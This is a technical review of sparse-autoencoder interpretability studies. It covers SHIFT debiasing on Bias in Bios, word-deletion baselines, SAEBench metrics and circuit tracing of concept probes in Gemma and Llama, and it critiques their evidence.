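The paper compares SHIFT with several alternatives. Concept bottleneck probing starts from 20 keywords about the two professions, such as "triage", "hospital", "tenure" and "sabbatical". It measures how similar a biography's activations are to the model's activations for each keyword, then trains a probe on those 20 similarities alone. The random control ablates the same number of features as SHIFT, chosen at random. For two "skylines", the researchers used the balanced set, which SHIFT is not allowed to use, to find the features or neurons with the largest effect on the gender signal. The oracle is a probe trained on the balanced set. The researchers also tried SHIFT with neurons in place of features, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of the neurons.

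All figures below are percentage accuracies on the balanced set. The gender columns show how often the probe's output matches the person's gender, so a probe that does not use gender scores about 50. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
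|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
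| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

The profession and gender columns contain more information than they seem to. For male professors and female nurses, a probe that gets the profession right also matches the gender. For female professors and male nurses, it can match only one of the two. With four groups of equal size, and P and G for the profession and gender accuracies in per cent, it follows that

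accuracy on male professors and female nurses = P + G − 50

accuracy on female professors and male nurses = P − G + 50

Pythia's original probe therefore gets 99.3% of the first pair right and only 24.5% of the second. It classifies about three quarters of male nurses as professors, and about the same share of female professors as nurses. SHIFT and retraining remove most of this dependence on gender, but not quite all of it. SHIFT changes the two figures to 92.5% and 84.5%, and retraining changes them to 95.1% and 91.1%.

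The ablation did more damage on Gemma, where accuracy on male professors and female nurses fell from 99.6% to 77.5%, so the 43 features must have carried information about profession as well. Retraining restored the accuracy. Gender predicts the label perfectly in the retraining data, yet the retrained probe's output matched gender only 52.4% of the time. This supports SHIFT, because the probe could have learned to use gender again if the ablation had left a strong gender signal.

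That figure describes a profession probe, which may not have used a weaker gender signal once a stronger profession signal was available. The figure therefore does not show that the ablation erased gender from the activations. A new probe trained to predict gender might still succeed on them.

The random control is also weaker than it looks. In the SAEs for Pythia's residual stream, only 22 to 45% of the features fired in a batch of 512 tokens, so many of the randomly chosen features are probably inactive on most biographies, and ablating an inactive feature changes nothing. The neuron skyline is more informative. Marks and colleagues say it performs poorly because the neurons that most influence the gender signal are also useful for recognising the profession, whereas SAE features separate the two much better. But a set of word detectors would separate them too, since "she" and "nurse" are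 different words.

None of the comparisons deletes words from the biographies. Concept bottleneck probing comes closest because it builds its inputs from a word list, but that list describes the professions, and the gendered words stay in the text. Even so, on Gemma it did far better than SHIFT without retraining, and its worst-group accuracy was only six points below that of SHIFT with retraining.

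### Ablating only the embedding features

If ablating a few token detectors at the embedding repairs the probe, most of the gender signal in these biographies must come from individual words. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) reported this test in an appendix to *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. They repeated the Pythia experiment with SAEs at different places in the model and measured profession accuracy.

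| Where the ablated features are | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|
| No ablation | 59% |
| Embedding and layers 0–4 | 88% |
| Embedding only | 86% |
| Layers 0–4 only | 84% |
| Layers 3–4 only | 81% |
| Layers 3–4, residual stream only | 79% |
| Layer 4, residual stream only, with a TopK SAE | 90% |

(A TopK SAE is a newer design that keeps a fixed number of the most active features and sets the rest to zero. The other rows use standard SAEs.)

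The Alignment Forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* replicated the comparison with the 55 features that Marks and colleagues had ablated. Ten of them are embedding features. Ablating only these ten gave an accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, close to the 88.5% and 76% from ablating all 55. Ablating only the other 45 gave a similar accuracy of 84% but a considerably lower worst-group accuracy of 58.5%.

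Ablating the other 45 features raises accuracy a great deal on its own, but adds only 2.9 points once the ten embedding features are gone. Ablating either set therefore seems to remove largely the same information. For the reasons given earlier, this result is consistent with the 45 features carrying copies of the word "she" and with their representing the woman herself.

The last row of the table gives less support to the critics of SHIFT. A single SAE at layer 4, where the probe takes its input, did slightly better than the 16 SAEs of the original experiment, so there is no need to intervene on the embedding. However, the residual stream at layer 4 still contains much of what the embedding put there, and this SAE's features may include pronoun detectors as well as more abstract ones, which the accuracy cannot distinguish.

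### Deleting the words

The next experiment in *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* removes pronouns, possessive pronouns and gendered honorifics from the biographies, without using an SAE, and trains a new probe on the biased data. At layer 1 of Pythia-70M, this probe reached an accuracy of 93.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 89.2%. SHIFT with retraining is the natural comparison because it also trains a probe after the removal, and it reached 93.1% and 89.0%.

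| What was removed (Pythia-70M) | Layer of the probe | New training after removal | Accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | No | 61.9 | 24.4 |
| 10 embedding features | 4 | No | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| 45 other features | 4 | No | 84 | 58.5 |
| All 55 features | 4 | No | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| All 55 features | 4 | Yes | 93.1 | 89.0 |
| Gendered words | 4 | Yes | 86.5 | – |
| Gendered words | 1 | Yes | 93.7 | 89.2 |

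Whether word deletion matches SHIFT depends on the layer. At layer 4, where Marks and colleagues trained their probe, word deletion reached only 86.5%, 6.6 points below SHIFT with retraining. The baseline is fair if the goal is just a good profession classifier, because the classifier can use layer 1 instead. It is less convincing as evidence about what the features in layer 4 do.

The post does not explain the lower figure at layer 4. By that layer, the model may have combined the first names and family words that the deletion leaves in place into a gender signal that the new probe picks up. If so, the result would be modest evidence that later layers represent more than pronouns. Alternatively, missing pronouns make the text ungrammatical, which may distort the activations more in later layers. The probe's gender accuracy would help decide between these explanations, because only the first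 predicts accuracy well above 50%.

The texts make the baseline's success less surprising. The nurse's biography mentioned earlier, which the post reproduces, contains "she" four times and "her" once. After the deletion, the only direct evidence of gender is "Alison", which occurs twice, and "mother". The same biography contains "Nurse", "Nurses" or "Nursing" five times, and a professor's biography printed next to it contains "Professor" twice. In texts like these, a probe can find either the intended or the unintended label from a word or two. The surviving first names probably do little harm because each is rare. A probe that averages over many biographies can learn a lot from "she" but very little from "Alison".

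### A probe that can only count words

The most extreme version of the experiment does without the language model's layers altogether. The post describes a probe on the embeddings alone, averaged over all positions. Write e(w) for the embedding of the token w. The probe's score for a text of T tokens is then

S = (1/T) · [s(w₁) + … + s(w_T)] + c, where s(w) = θ·e(w)

Each word has a fixed weight s(w), whatever the context, and the score is the average weight plus a constant. The score therefore reflects only token influence, and the probe can't distinguish a "her" that refers to the subject from one that refers to the subject's wife.

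It still did well. An oracle version trained on unbiased data reached 89%, and a version trained on the biased data without the gendered words reached 92.7%. These figures show that the task is easy to do with word counts, but they can't be compared directly with SHIFT's results on Pythia because they come from a different model, which the post does not name. Pythia's own embeddings worked less well.

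Oddly, the repaired probe beat the oracle. The post attributes this to the random seed, which suggests that results can vary by a few points between runs. If so, the difference between 93.7% for word deletion and 93.1% for SHIFT is too small to be meaningful. The 6.6-point difference at layer 4 is harder to dismiss, though a few more seeds would make it more convincing too.

### What the word experiments prove

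Word counts can solve the nurse-and-professor version of Bias in Bios, and a short list of words is enough to remove most of the unintended signal. A method's success on this task is therefore poor evidence that its features represent anything more abstract than words. The post criticizes the dataset and states that its results do not show that SHIFT is a bad method. Its SHIFT experiments use only Pythia-70M, but it extends the criticism to the Gemma results because they use the same data.

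However, the experiments do not show that all the later-layer features are word detectors. A classifier that only counts words shows how well word counts can work on these texts, but the model may still compute something richer. Removing the 45 later features while leaving the embedding features in place raised worst-group accuracy from 24.4% to 58.5%, so the later features carry a good part of the gender signal. It is still unclear whether they respond to pronouns, to a wider list of feminine words, or to the gender of the person described.

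Marks and colleagues left embedding features out of the Gemma experiment because the available embedding SAEs were experimental and had only 4,000 features. All 43 features they removed were in attention layers, MLP layers or the residual stream after a layer. This rules out the simplest explanation, that SHIFT works only by ablating embedding features. But a feature in the residual stream after Gemma's first layer is only one layer from the embedding and may be just as tied to particular tokens.

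A model could still have a more general representation of gender even if we found a pronoun detector in a late layer. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, describes a problem called feature absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with separate features for "pig" and "mammal" would need two active features whenever a pig comes up. Training rewards having fewer active features, which pushes the SAE toward learning one feature for "pig" and another for "mammal, except pig". Such splits can be quite arbitrary. In the paper's example, a feature for words that start with S might fire on 95% of these words and inexplicably fail on the rest.

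The same could happen with gender. Suppose the model has a single direction for "this text is about a woman", which is active on "she" and many other tokens. The SAE might learn a "she" feature that includes this direction, and a second feature that represents the same concept on the other tokens. The circuit would then contain what looks like a pronoun detector, but ablating it would also remove part of the model's representation that the text is about a woman. Counting the word detectors in a circuit may therefore overstate how much the model itself relies on words. Marks and colleagues did not test whether this happens in the biography circuit.

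### The reply in defence of SHIFT

A reply under *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* accepts the post's main criticism, that someone with the same resources as SHIFT could have matched its performance on this task by deleting words. The reply then distinguishes two questions such an experiment can answer, whether a method works as intended and whether it outperforms simpler methods.

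On the first point, the result still stands. The retrained classifier could have relearned gender if the ablations had removed too little information about it, but it didn't. On the second point, the word-deletion baseline refutes any claim that SHIFT has an advantage on this dataset. The commenter believes people often underrate such baselines.

The commenter finds it "a bit shaky" to argue that this task just happened to be easy and that SHIFT would do as well on a harder one. If SHIFT worked here only because ablating the features amounts to deleting gendered words, it would presumably fail wherever deletion fails. The commenter sees "very weak evidence" that SHIFT would work more generally in the results that Marks and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues obtained without embedding features. This seems about right, because those results show that later features are enough to repair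 the probe, but only on the same task that word deletion solves.

According to the reply, SHIFT also has an advantage over deletion because an annotator may discover the unwanted correlation while reading through a circuit. To delete the right words, one has to know about the correlation in advance.

When the goal is to remove a spurious concept, it hardly matters whether the circuit consists of word detectors. If someone finds that the circuit of a supposed profession classifier is full of features for "she" and "her", they learn that the classifier is unreliable and which words to delete. The token-influence confound is a problem only if they then claim to have found the model's representation of gender. The biography experiment did not test this kind of discovery, because Marks and colleagues created the correlation when they selected the data and so knew what to look for in the features.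 A proper test would give annotators a classifier with a flaw they had not been told about and compare the circuit with simpler aids, such as a list of the words with the largest effect on the score.

### Automating SHIFT

The embedding test was a side issue for Karvonen and colleagues. Their main aim was to turn SHIFT into an automatic measure of how good an SAE is, on the assumption that a better SAE lets one remove gender more cleanly. Their version applies the probe directly to the output of a single SAE and scores each feature by

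importance of feature i = (θ·vᵢ) × (mean of fᵢ over positives − mean of fᵢ over negatives)

This is the exact effect on the difference between the two classes' average scores. Like the attribution scores described earlier, it ranks a feature for "she" and a feature for the subject's gender by the same rule.

The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaces the human annotator. It receives five texts on which the feature fires strongly and the tokens that the feature promotes, then rates how closely the feature is related to each concept, from 0 to 4. The instructions reserve a 4 for features whose examples and promoted tokens mostly have a clear relation to the concept. A pronoun detector and a representation of the person would both easily earn a 4 for gender. Like the original procedure, the automatic one doesn't require the annotator to distinguish between them.

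The judge is also only moderately reliable. The researchers labelled 60 examples by hand and adjusted the judge's instructions until its ratings agreed reasonably well with theirs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. Scores with and without the judge had a correlation of 0.81, so it made little difference to the ranking of SAEs.

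The final score puts the improvement on a scale from the biased probe to the oracle:

score = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy of the biased probe) / (accuracy of the oracle − accuracy of the biased probe)

For the original Pythia results, the formula gives (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 for the 55 features and (85.6 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.76 for the ten embedding features. An SAE that had learned nothing beyond individual words could therefore get a high score, so a high score is not a sign that the SAE has found an abstract concept. The score can still be useful for its intended purpose, since an SAE with clean word features is arguably better than one with muddled ones.

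### Same data, different probes

Karvonen and colleagues found that training on the ambiguous biographies does not reliably produce a gender probe. The table shows the accuracies of their biased probes on balanced data.

| Model and professions | Gender | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professor and nurse | 77% | 72% |
| Pythia-70M, architect and journalist | 86% | 63% |
| Gemma-2-2B, professor and nurse | 64% | 86% |
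| Gemma-2-2B, architect and journalist | 69% | 80% |

Pythia's probes relied mostly on gender and Gemma's mostly on profession. The balance also depended on training settings such as batch size, the number of examples processed before each adjustment to the probe. With a large batch size, the Gemma probe's gender accuracy fell below 55%, while a smaller batch size led to a more even mixture. Using another layer and other settings, Marks and colleagues had trained a Gemma probe that relied more on gender, with 81.9% accuracy for gender and 67.7% for profession.

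When two signals predict the label equally well, training details such as batch size can determine which one the probe uses. Another researcher who used a different batch size might therefore get a rather different circuit from the same biographies.

Because Gemma's probes relied on profession, Karvonen and colleagues reversed the task for this model by ablating profession features and checking whether the probe became better at predicting gender. With the best SAE, gender accuracy rose from 64% to 83% for professors and nurses, and from 69% to 94% for architects and journalists.

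This reversed task might be a more demanding test of word deletion than the original. A few pronouns and honorifics provide much of the evidence for gender in a biography, but the words that indicate a profession are hard to list completely. Someone who deleted "nurse" would still have to deal with "patients", "ward", "clinic" and the names of hospitals. A short list might be enough here too, but Karvonen and colleagues did not run a word-deletion baseline in either direction.

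### Product reviews

The same study uses a second dataset of Amazon reviews, labeled by product category and customer rating. The category pairs include books versus CDs and vinyl, and pet supplies versus office products. As with the biographies, the researchers selected reviews so that category and sentiment always coincided, trained a probe on them, and tried to remove one of the two signals. They used only Gemma because probes on Pythia-70M identified the category poorly. Karvonen and colleagues report that their findings about SAEs from the biographies also held for the reviews.

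The reply to the Alignment Forum post suggests using this task to compare SHIFT with word deletion, a baseline the study doesn't include for the reviews. The suggestion is sensible because customers can express dissatisfaction without any typically negative word, as in "stopped working after two days". Deleting "terrible" and "disappointed" would leave that sentence unchanged. If SHIFT could still remove the sentiment signal where a reasonable word list failed, it would be hard to maintain that the two methods are equivalent. But most reviews may contain enough words like "great" and "awful" for deletion to work well on average. Control experiments are needed to determine how well word-only classifiers do on other tasks.

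Even if SHIFT won that comparison, the features it removed could still be word detectors that cover more words than the researcher had thought of. The comparison would be fairer if the word list came from the data, for instance the words that best predict sentiment in a separate set of reviews.

### From one experiment to a benchmark

Few datasets have two suitable labels, as Bias in Bios does with gender and profession, so Karvonen and colleagues added a test that works with any set of classes, called Targeted Probe Perturbation. They train one probe per class, ablate the features with the largest effect on one probe, and check whether its accuracy drops while the other probes keep theirs. On a dataset of professions, an SAE with separate detectors for the words "nurse", "attorney" and "dentist" could score very well, because the test measures how separate the features are and these words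 rarely appear in the same biography.

As a check, the researchers also ran this test on an untrained SAE with random weights, which did relatively well when they left out the language-model judge. They think this happened because about 9,000 of its features were active at a time, far more than the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's residual stream. A targeted drop in a probe's accuracy therefore doesn't require meaningful features, let alone conceptual ones.

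Both tests became part of *SAEBench*, in which Karvonen and colleagues evaluated more than 200 SAEs of seven types on eight measures. Its version of SHIFT is called Spurious Correlation Removal and ablates between 5 and 500 features. The standard number is 20, because a person could still inspect that many by hand. Matryoshka SAEs, one of the newer designs, did best on this test.

*SAEBench* argues that ablation is a strict test. Steering a few features can change a model's behaviour even if a concept is spread over many, but setting features to zero removes the concept's influence completely only if the researcher has found all the features that carry it. This is true of influence on the probe, so the argument covers only the information the probe uses. If the probe gets its information about gender from pronouns, the researcher has to find only the pronoun features, and the score can be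 perfect even though a representation of the person survives elsewhere in the model.

The score compares an ablated probe with the biased probe and the oracle. It doesn't include a comparison with word deletion, so a high score doesn't show whether deletion would have worked as well. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baseline methods outperform SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks, which they keep for coverage. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) later used the same score to test whether combinations of SAEs outperform single ones. The score is reasonable enough for ranking SAEs, since all of them are applied to the same probe, but such a ranking is not evidence that the winning SAE contains a gender concept.

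The Alignment Forum post lists these studies and the work of Casademunt and colleagues (2025) on concept ablation fine-tuning among the follow-ups to SHIFT with promising results on more complex datasets. Concept ablation fine-tuning removes unwanted concepts from a model's activations during fine-tuning, so that the model learns its new task without them. The commenter who replied to the post guesses that, apart from the Amazon reviews, the tasks in these papers are not suitable for a comparison with word deletion.

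*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* proposes applications where a word list should help less. One is a deception probe, which would have to rely on something the model computes, because a lie need not contain any particular word. Another is removing a preference for flattery from a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training. The post argues that in both cases SHIFT would have to outperform token-level ablations and ordinary linear probes, preferably by enough to justify training the SAEs.

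## Ablation and feature inspection in circuits traced to probes

Gender and profession are easy to identify from single words, so the biographies could not show what a feature circuit looks like for a concept that should require more than single words. In August 2026, Palit and colleagues traced circuits for four candidates in two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B: toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. Their method, Concept-Targeted Attribution, traces a probe score back through the features of a cross-layer transcoder.

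Their ablations give good evidence that many of the features behind the probe score differ from those behind the next token. But a set of word detectors would have produced the same results, and the features they describe one by one respond mostly to particular words, names or styles of text.

### The four probes

Each probe separates two sets of texts, with each text at most 60 tokens long. The table gives the layer the researchers chose for each circuit and the probe's accuracy on held-out texts at that layer.

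| Concept | Positive texts | Negative texts | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Toxic sentences from the ParaDetox dataset | Polite rewrites of such sentences | Layer 22, 90.0% | Layer 14, 90.9% |
| Sentiment | Positive film reviews | Negative film reviews | Layer 21, 80.1% | Layer 15, 63.0% |
| Reasoning | Questions that require linking several facts | Trivia questions about a single fact | Layer 15, 87.6% | Layer 9, 76.5% |
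| Truthfulness | True statements | False statements | Layer 14, 88.2% | Layer 1, 55.2% |

The truthfulness data combine statements about cities, Spanish–English translations and counterfactual statements, because a probe trained on cities alone might learn something specific to geography.

The researchers computed a difference-in-means direction from the last token's activations at each layer. Among the layers with near-peak accuracy, they looked for the "belief point", where the average score of the positive texts rises most steeply from one layer to the next. They did this rather than pick the most accurate layer because a late layer may only retain what an earlier one computed. The idea is sensible, but each layer has its own probe direction and residual stream activations usually grow in norm with depth, so a steep rise may partly reflect a change of scale. For toxicity in Gemma, the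 belief point is layer 22 of 26, although the label is linearly decodable from early layers on.

They also removed from each concept's direction its overlap with the preceding ones. The largest remaining cosine between two directions was 0.069, which Palit and colleagues take as confirmation that the model itself keeps the concepts apart. A procedure designed to remove overlap would give a small number for almost any model, so this is weak evidence. (The appendix describes the traced direction as the plain difference in means, which leaves it unclear whether this step affected the circuits.)

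### From a probe score to a graph

The graph for a prompt has features at particular token positions as its nodes. The strength of the link from a feature at layer ℓ to one at a later layer ℓ′ is

attribution = Σ f(ℓ→s) · J(s→ℓ′) · g(ℓ′), summed over the layers s from ℓ to ℓ′

Here f(ℓ→s) is the direction in which the first feature writes to layer s, and g(ℓ′) is the direction the second feature reads. J(s→ℓ′) describes how a small change in the MLP output at layer s and one token position affects the MLP input at layer ℓ′ and another position. For the final links into the target, the probe direction θ replaces g.

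A cross-layer feature writes to several layers, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a link as the sum of all these writes. A strong link can therefore represent a direct effect within one layer or many small effects spread over ten, and the graph does not show which.

To make the graphs readable, the researchers kept the features that together account for 80% of the effect on the target, then the links that account for 95% of what remained. They built two graphs for each prompt, one for the probe score and one for the next-token logit. This gave them three sets of features to ablate: those only in the probe graph, those only in the logit graph, and those in both.

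### What the ablations changed

The table shows the probe score after each ablation. The percentage in brackets is the share of prompts on which the model's most likely next token changed.

| Model and concept | Full model | Probe-only features ablated | Logit-only features ablated | Shared features ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
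| Gemma, sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Gemma, reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Gemma, truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |
| Llama, toxicity | 0.43 | −0.10 (0%) | 0.43 (100%) | 0.67 (78%) |
| Llama, sentiment | −0.47 | 2.40 (0%) | −0.48 (100%) | 0.45 (25%) |
| Llama, reasoning | 0.60 | 0.39 (0%) | 0.57 (100%) | −0.33 (58%) |
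| Llama, truthfulness | 0.11 | 0.11 (0%) | 0.09 (100%) | 0.08 (17%) |

Toxicity in Gemma is the clearest case. Ablating about 190 probe-only features removed 60% of the score and never changed the next token. Ablating about 347 logit-only features changed the next token every time and lowered the score by less than 1%. Palit and colleagues call this pattern a double dissociation, a term from the study of brain injuries, where damage to each of two areas impairs a different ability.

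However, their conclusion that concept encoding and generation use "causally non-overlapping circuits" is too strong. For toxicity, ablating the features shared by both graphs lowered Gemma's score slightly more than ablating the probe-only features did. For truthfulness, ablating the shared features removed 93% of the score, compared with 29% for the probe-only features, and changed the next token on two thirds of the prompts. Ablating the probe-only features for truthfulness also changed the next token in a quarter of cases, so they weren't cleanly separate from generation either. Palit and colleagues suggest that checking facts partly relies on the same mechanisms as generating text.

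The reasoning result has the opposite sign. Gemma's score was already negative on all test prompts, and ablating the probe-only features raised it by 5.05, about a quarter of its magnitude. Removing features that supposedly detect reasoning thus moved the probe's score toward reasoning. Palit and colleagues explain that the probe registers the absence of a reasoning signal at the last token, and that the model encodes the concept only weakly on these prompts. But a negative score does not necessarily mean a negative classification, because the probe's threshold lies halfway between the two class averages and can be negative too.

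The sentiment result on Llama is also odd. All the prompts were negative reviews, and ablation raised the score from −0.47 to 2.40, which is five times as far from zero on the positive side. Palit and colleagues nevertheless regard the increase as the expected move toward zero. The probe is only 63% accurate, so a score of 2.40 is hard to interpret.

The result for Llama's truthfulness circuit is essentially null. The probe is barely better than chance, the circuit contains about 11 probe-only features, and ablating them changed the score by 0.001. Palit and colleagues acknowledge that this circuit is too weak to show an effect. The method did not produce a large circuit for a probe that had learned almost nothing, which is somewhat reassuring, but this result can't count as a replication of the dissociation.

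The percentages may also rest on fewer prompts than the paper suggests. It mentions 50 prompts per concept for these experiments, which would make every percentage a multiple of 2, but 25%, 67% and 17% are not. Twelve prompts would give all three, as well as the 92% for reasoning, so perhaps some prompts were dropped.

### Why the dissociation fits word detectors too

Suppose that a toxicity probe depends entirely on detectors for swear words. Ablating those detectors lowers the probe's score but may well not change the predicted next token, because the continuation of "He forgot the damn keys and" depends mainly on grammar and topic. Ablating the grammar and topic features instead changes the continuation but not the swear-word detectors. We would expect the same double dissociation from features that represent toxicity itself.

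The pattern is also less surprising given how the researchers chose the features. A feature enters the probe-only set because attribution assigns it a sizeable effect on the probe and little effect on the logit. If those estimates are roughly right, ablating the set has to lower the probe score and leave the next token mostly unchanged. The experiment is therefore a good check on the attribution method, but weaker evidence that the model has two separate systems for recognising a concept and for choosing words.

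Palit and colleagues do not report ablating an equal number of random features or using a crossed design. The logit-only ablation partly makes up for the missing random control. It removed more features than the probe-only ablation and left the score intact, so removing a few hundred features doesn't always lower the score. No comparable ablation supports the claim about generation. In Gemma, the logit-only sets were 1.8 to 4.1 times as large as the probe-only sets, and ablating 539 features of any kind might change the next token most of the time.

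Counting changes in the most likely token is also a coarse measure. If the probability of "removed" falls from 0.9 to 0.4 but it remains the most likely token, the table records no change. Comparing the full next-token distribution before and after the ablation would show how independent the probe-only features are of generation.

The drop in a raw score also doesn't measure how well the features tell the classes apart. Suppose positive reviews score 30 on average and negative reviews 10, and a feature that responds to the style of film reviews contributes 12 to both. Ablating it lowers the averages to 18 and −2. The feature accounts for 40% of the average score for positive reviews, yet the two classes are still 20 points apart. To measure that separation, a researcher would have to ablate the features on both classes and report the change in the gap. The toxicity figures don't include the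 score of the polite rewrites, so a reader can't tell whether 41.3 is a typical score for a toxic sentence or for a polite one.

### What the features respond to

To find out which features matter on individual prompts, the researchers recorded which of the 100 most active features were present in each of 100 prompts. They then used a linear regression to predict the probe's margin, the distance between its score and the threshold. They also looked at the texts that activate the most useful features. In their notation, L0/F8116 is feature 8116 at layer 0.

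Toxicity has the simplest circuit. L0/F8116 fires on insults about a person's mental capacity, and L0/F4345 on strong expletives and slurs. Each fires in about half of the prompts, and the predicted margin shifts by more than 17 points when either does. The rank correlation between predicted and actual margins is above 0.66 at every layer and reaches 0.86 at layer 10. A feature at layer 0 has access to the token's embedding and whatever a single attention layer has brought in from other positions, so it can hardly depend on the meaning of the whole sentence. Palit and colleagues describe the circuit as "lexically grounded". The two layer 0 features dominate, though the circuit also includes a layer 5 feature that Palit and colleagues associate with harmful framing in context.

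For sentiment, the feature with the largest regression weight is again L0/F4345. It is present in 87 of 100 prompts and fires almost equally on positive and negative reviews, so Palit and colleagues interpret it as a detector of film-review style. This description and the slur description from the toxicity circuit can't both be complete, since 87 out of 100 film reviews surely don't contain slurs. Perhaps the feature fires strongly on slurs and weakly on opinionated writing in general. The regression would miss that difference because it uses only whether a feature is present, a limitation that Palit and colleagues list. A researcher who had looked only at the toxicity circuit would have given this feature a name that doesn't fit the sentiment data.

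L6/F4508 is the closest to a direct test of whether features respond to words or to the concept. It fires on positive superlatives and intensifiers even in factual proper names, where they express no opinion, so its activation follows the words. L7/F5701 responds to expressions of surprise, regret and suspicion, which are more common in negative reviews but don't always express a negative view.

In the regression, these features account for at most 23% of the variance in the sentiment probe's margin, at layer 10, and only 8% at layer 21, where the researchers traced the circuit. Yet ablating the probe-only features at layer 21 removed more than the entire score. As the arithmetic above suggests, this may be because many of these features raise the score of all reviews alike. Palit and colleagues propose instead that polarity depends on metaphor and negation across the sentence, and that the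 probe reads it from a direction in the residual stream that can't be recovered from a list of active features. If so, the probe may represent sentiment quite well even though the circuit doesn't show how.

The most distinctive reasoning feature, L11/F9661, appears in the graphs of 71 reasoning prompts and no single-fact prompts. It fires on binary comparisons such as "formal or casual", which reflect how some questions are phrased. This undermines the claim that presenting both classes as general-knowledge questions controls for sentence structure. The paper's example of a reasoning question, about the director of *Spirited Away* and an earlier film of his, contains no such comparison, while "Is a tomato a fruit or a vegetable?" contains one and requires only a single fact. The appendix gives the same description and examples for a different feature, L0/F3969. This discrepancy matters because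 a feature at layer 0 would almost certainly be a word pattern, whereas one at layer 11 could be more abstract.

Palit and colleagues call the strongest truthfulness features falsehood detectors. One of them, L9/F2578, fires on place names, which they connect to false statements such as "The Capital of France is Berlin". But the true version also contains two place names. A feature would have to respond to the relation between France and Berlin to detect the error, and nothing in the description suggests that this one does. Only part of the dataset is about cities, so the feature may simply indicate that a statement belongs to that part, whose average score could differ from the rest.

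The descriptions of two other truthfulness features vary within the paper. The main text describes L9/F14198 as responding to factual claims in the style of a news agency, while a figure labels it as responding to city names. The paper describes L1/F3007 variously as a feature for names and academic institutions, for encyclopedic style, and for French text. Each description may be accurate for different examples, but the variation suggests that the labels are too unstable to support a claim about truth.

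### Paired toxic and polite sentences

Palit and colleagues argue that their toxicity probe can't depend on words because each toxic sentence in ParaDetox has a polite rewrite on the same topic. They conclude that the probe cannot rely on topical keywords and "strictly isolates the latent intent to harm". The claim about topical keywords is fair. If both versions are about football, the word "football" doesn't help to tell them apart.

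The second half doesn't follow, because the two versions use different words. "This damn report is garbage" and "This report is poor" share a topic and an opinion, but only the first contains "damn" and "garbage". A list of rude words would classify most such pairs correctly without any information about intent.

Pairing may even strengthen the influence of individual words. With n complete pairs, the difference between the class averages is the average of the differences within the pairs:

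θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ = (1/n) · Σ (activation of toxic version − activation of its rewrite)

Anything that both versions share cancels out on average, leaving the effect of replacing rude words with polite ones and whatever the model infers from those words. This holds only approximately for the researchers' probe, because they sampled each class at random. The slur detectors at layer 0 are what one would expect from such a direction.

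To isolate intent, the two versions would have to contain the same offensive words and differ in how someone uses them. The paper's opening example, a harassment report that quotes a toxic message in a neutral frame, would work. So would friends insulting each other affectionately, or a threat in polite language. Palit and colleagues don't report probe scores for such texts. If toxicity just means offensive wording, the circuit they found may be the right one, but then it isn't evidence about intent to harm.

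### The shape of the graph

Palit and colleagues also tested whether the structure of a circuit predicts the probe's accuracy. They computed 35 properties of each graph, such as its density and how much a few features dominate it, averaged them over 100 prompts for each concept and layer, and trained a model to predict the probe's accuracy at that layer. On Gemma, the rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.91, and the predictions explained 84% of the variance. A baseline that used only the layer's average accuracy reached a correlation of 0.08. Accurate probes tended to have concentrated circuits with a few strongly active features.

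The validation method may make these figures look better than they are. It keeps each combination of concept and layer entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, but it can train on layers 15 and 17 and test on layer 16 for the same concept. From the middle of the network onward, the circuits at adjacent layers share about 90% of their features, so the prediction can come close to interpolation. In a stricter test that leaves out an entire concept, Gemma still reached correlations of 0.93 to 0.95 for sentiment and reasoning, but Llama's ranged from −0.74 to 0.48.

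Even if the method predicted perfectly, it would be predicting accuracy on the labels, which a probe can achieve by counting words. If a few slur detectors accounted for nearly the whole score, they would form the kind of concentrated circuit that the method associates with a good probe. Concentration also separated good layers from bad ones most sharply for toxicity, the concept with the clearest word features.

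Word detectors could also explain why circuits for different prompts share a core. The most predictive features appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature, and Palit and colleagues infer that the model uses a stable mechanism. But common words recur across prompts, so the features that detect them would recur too.

### Frozen attention patterns

The first limitation Palit and colleagues name is that features the transcoder omits or merges with others can't appear in the circuit. The tracing tools may also favour early word features over whatever the model computes from them. If so, a circuit that looks like a list of words is weaker evidence for the token hypothesis than it seems.

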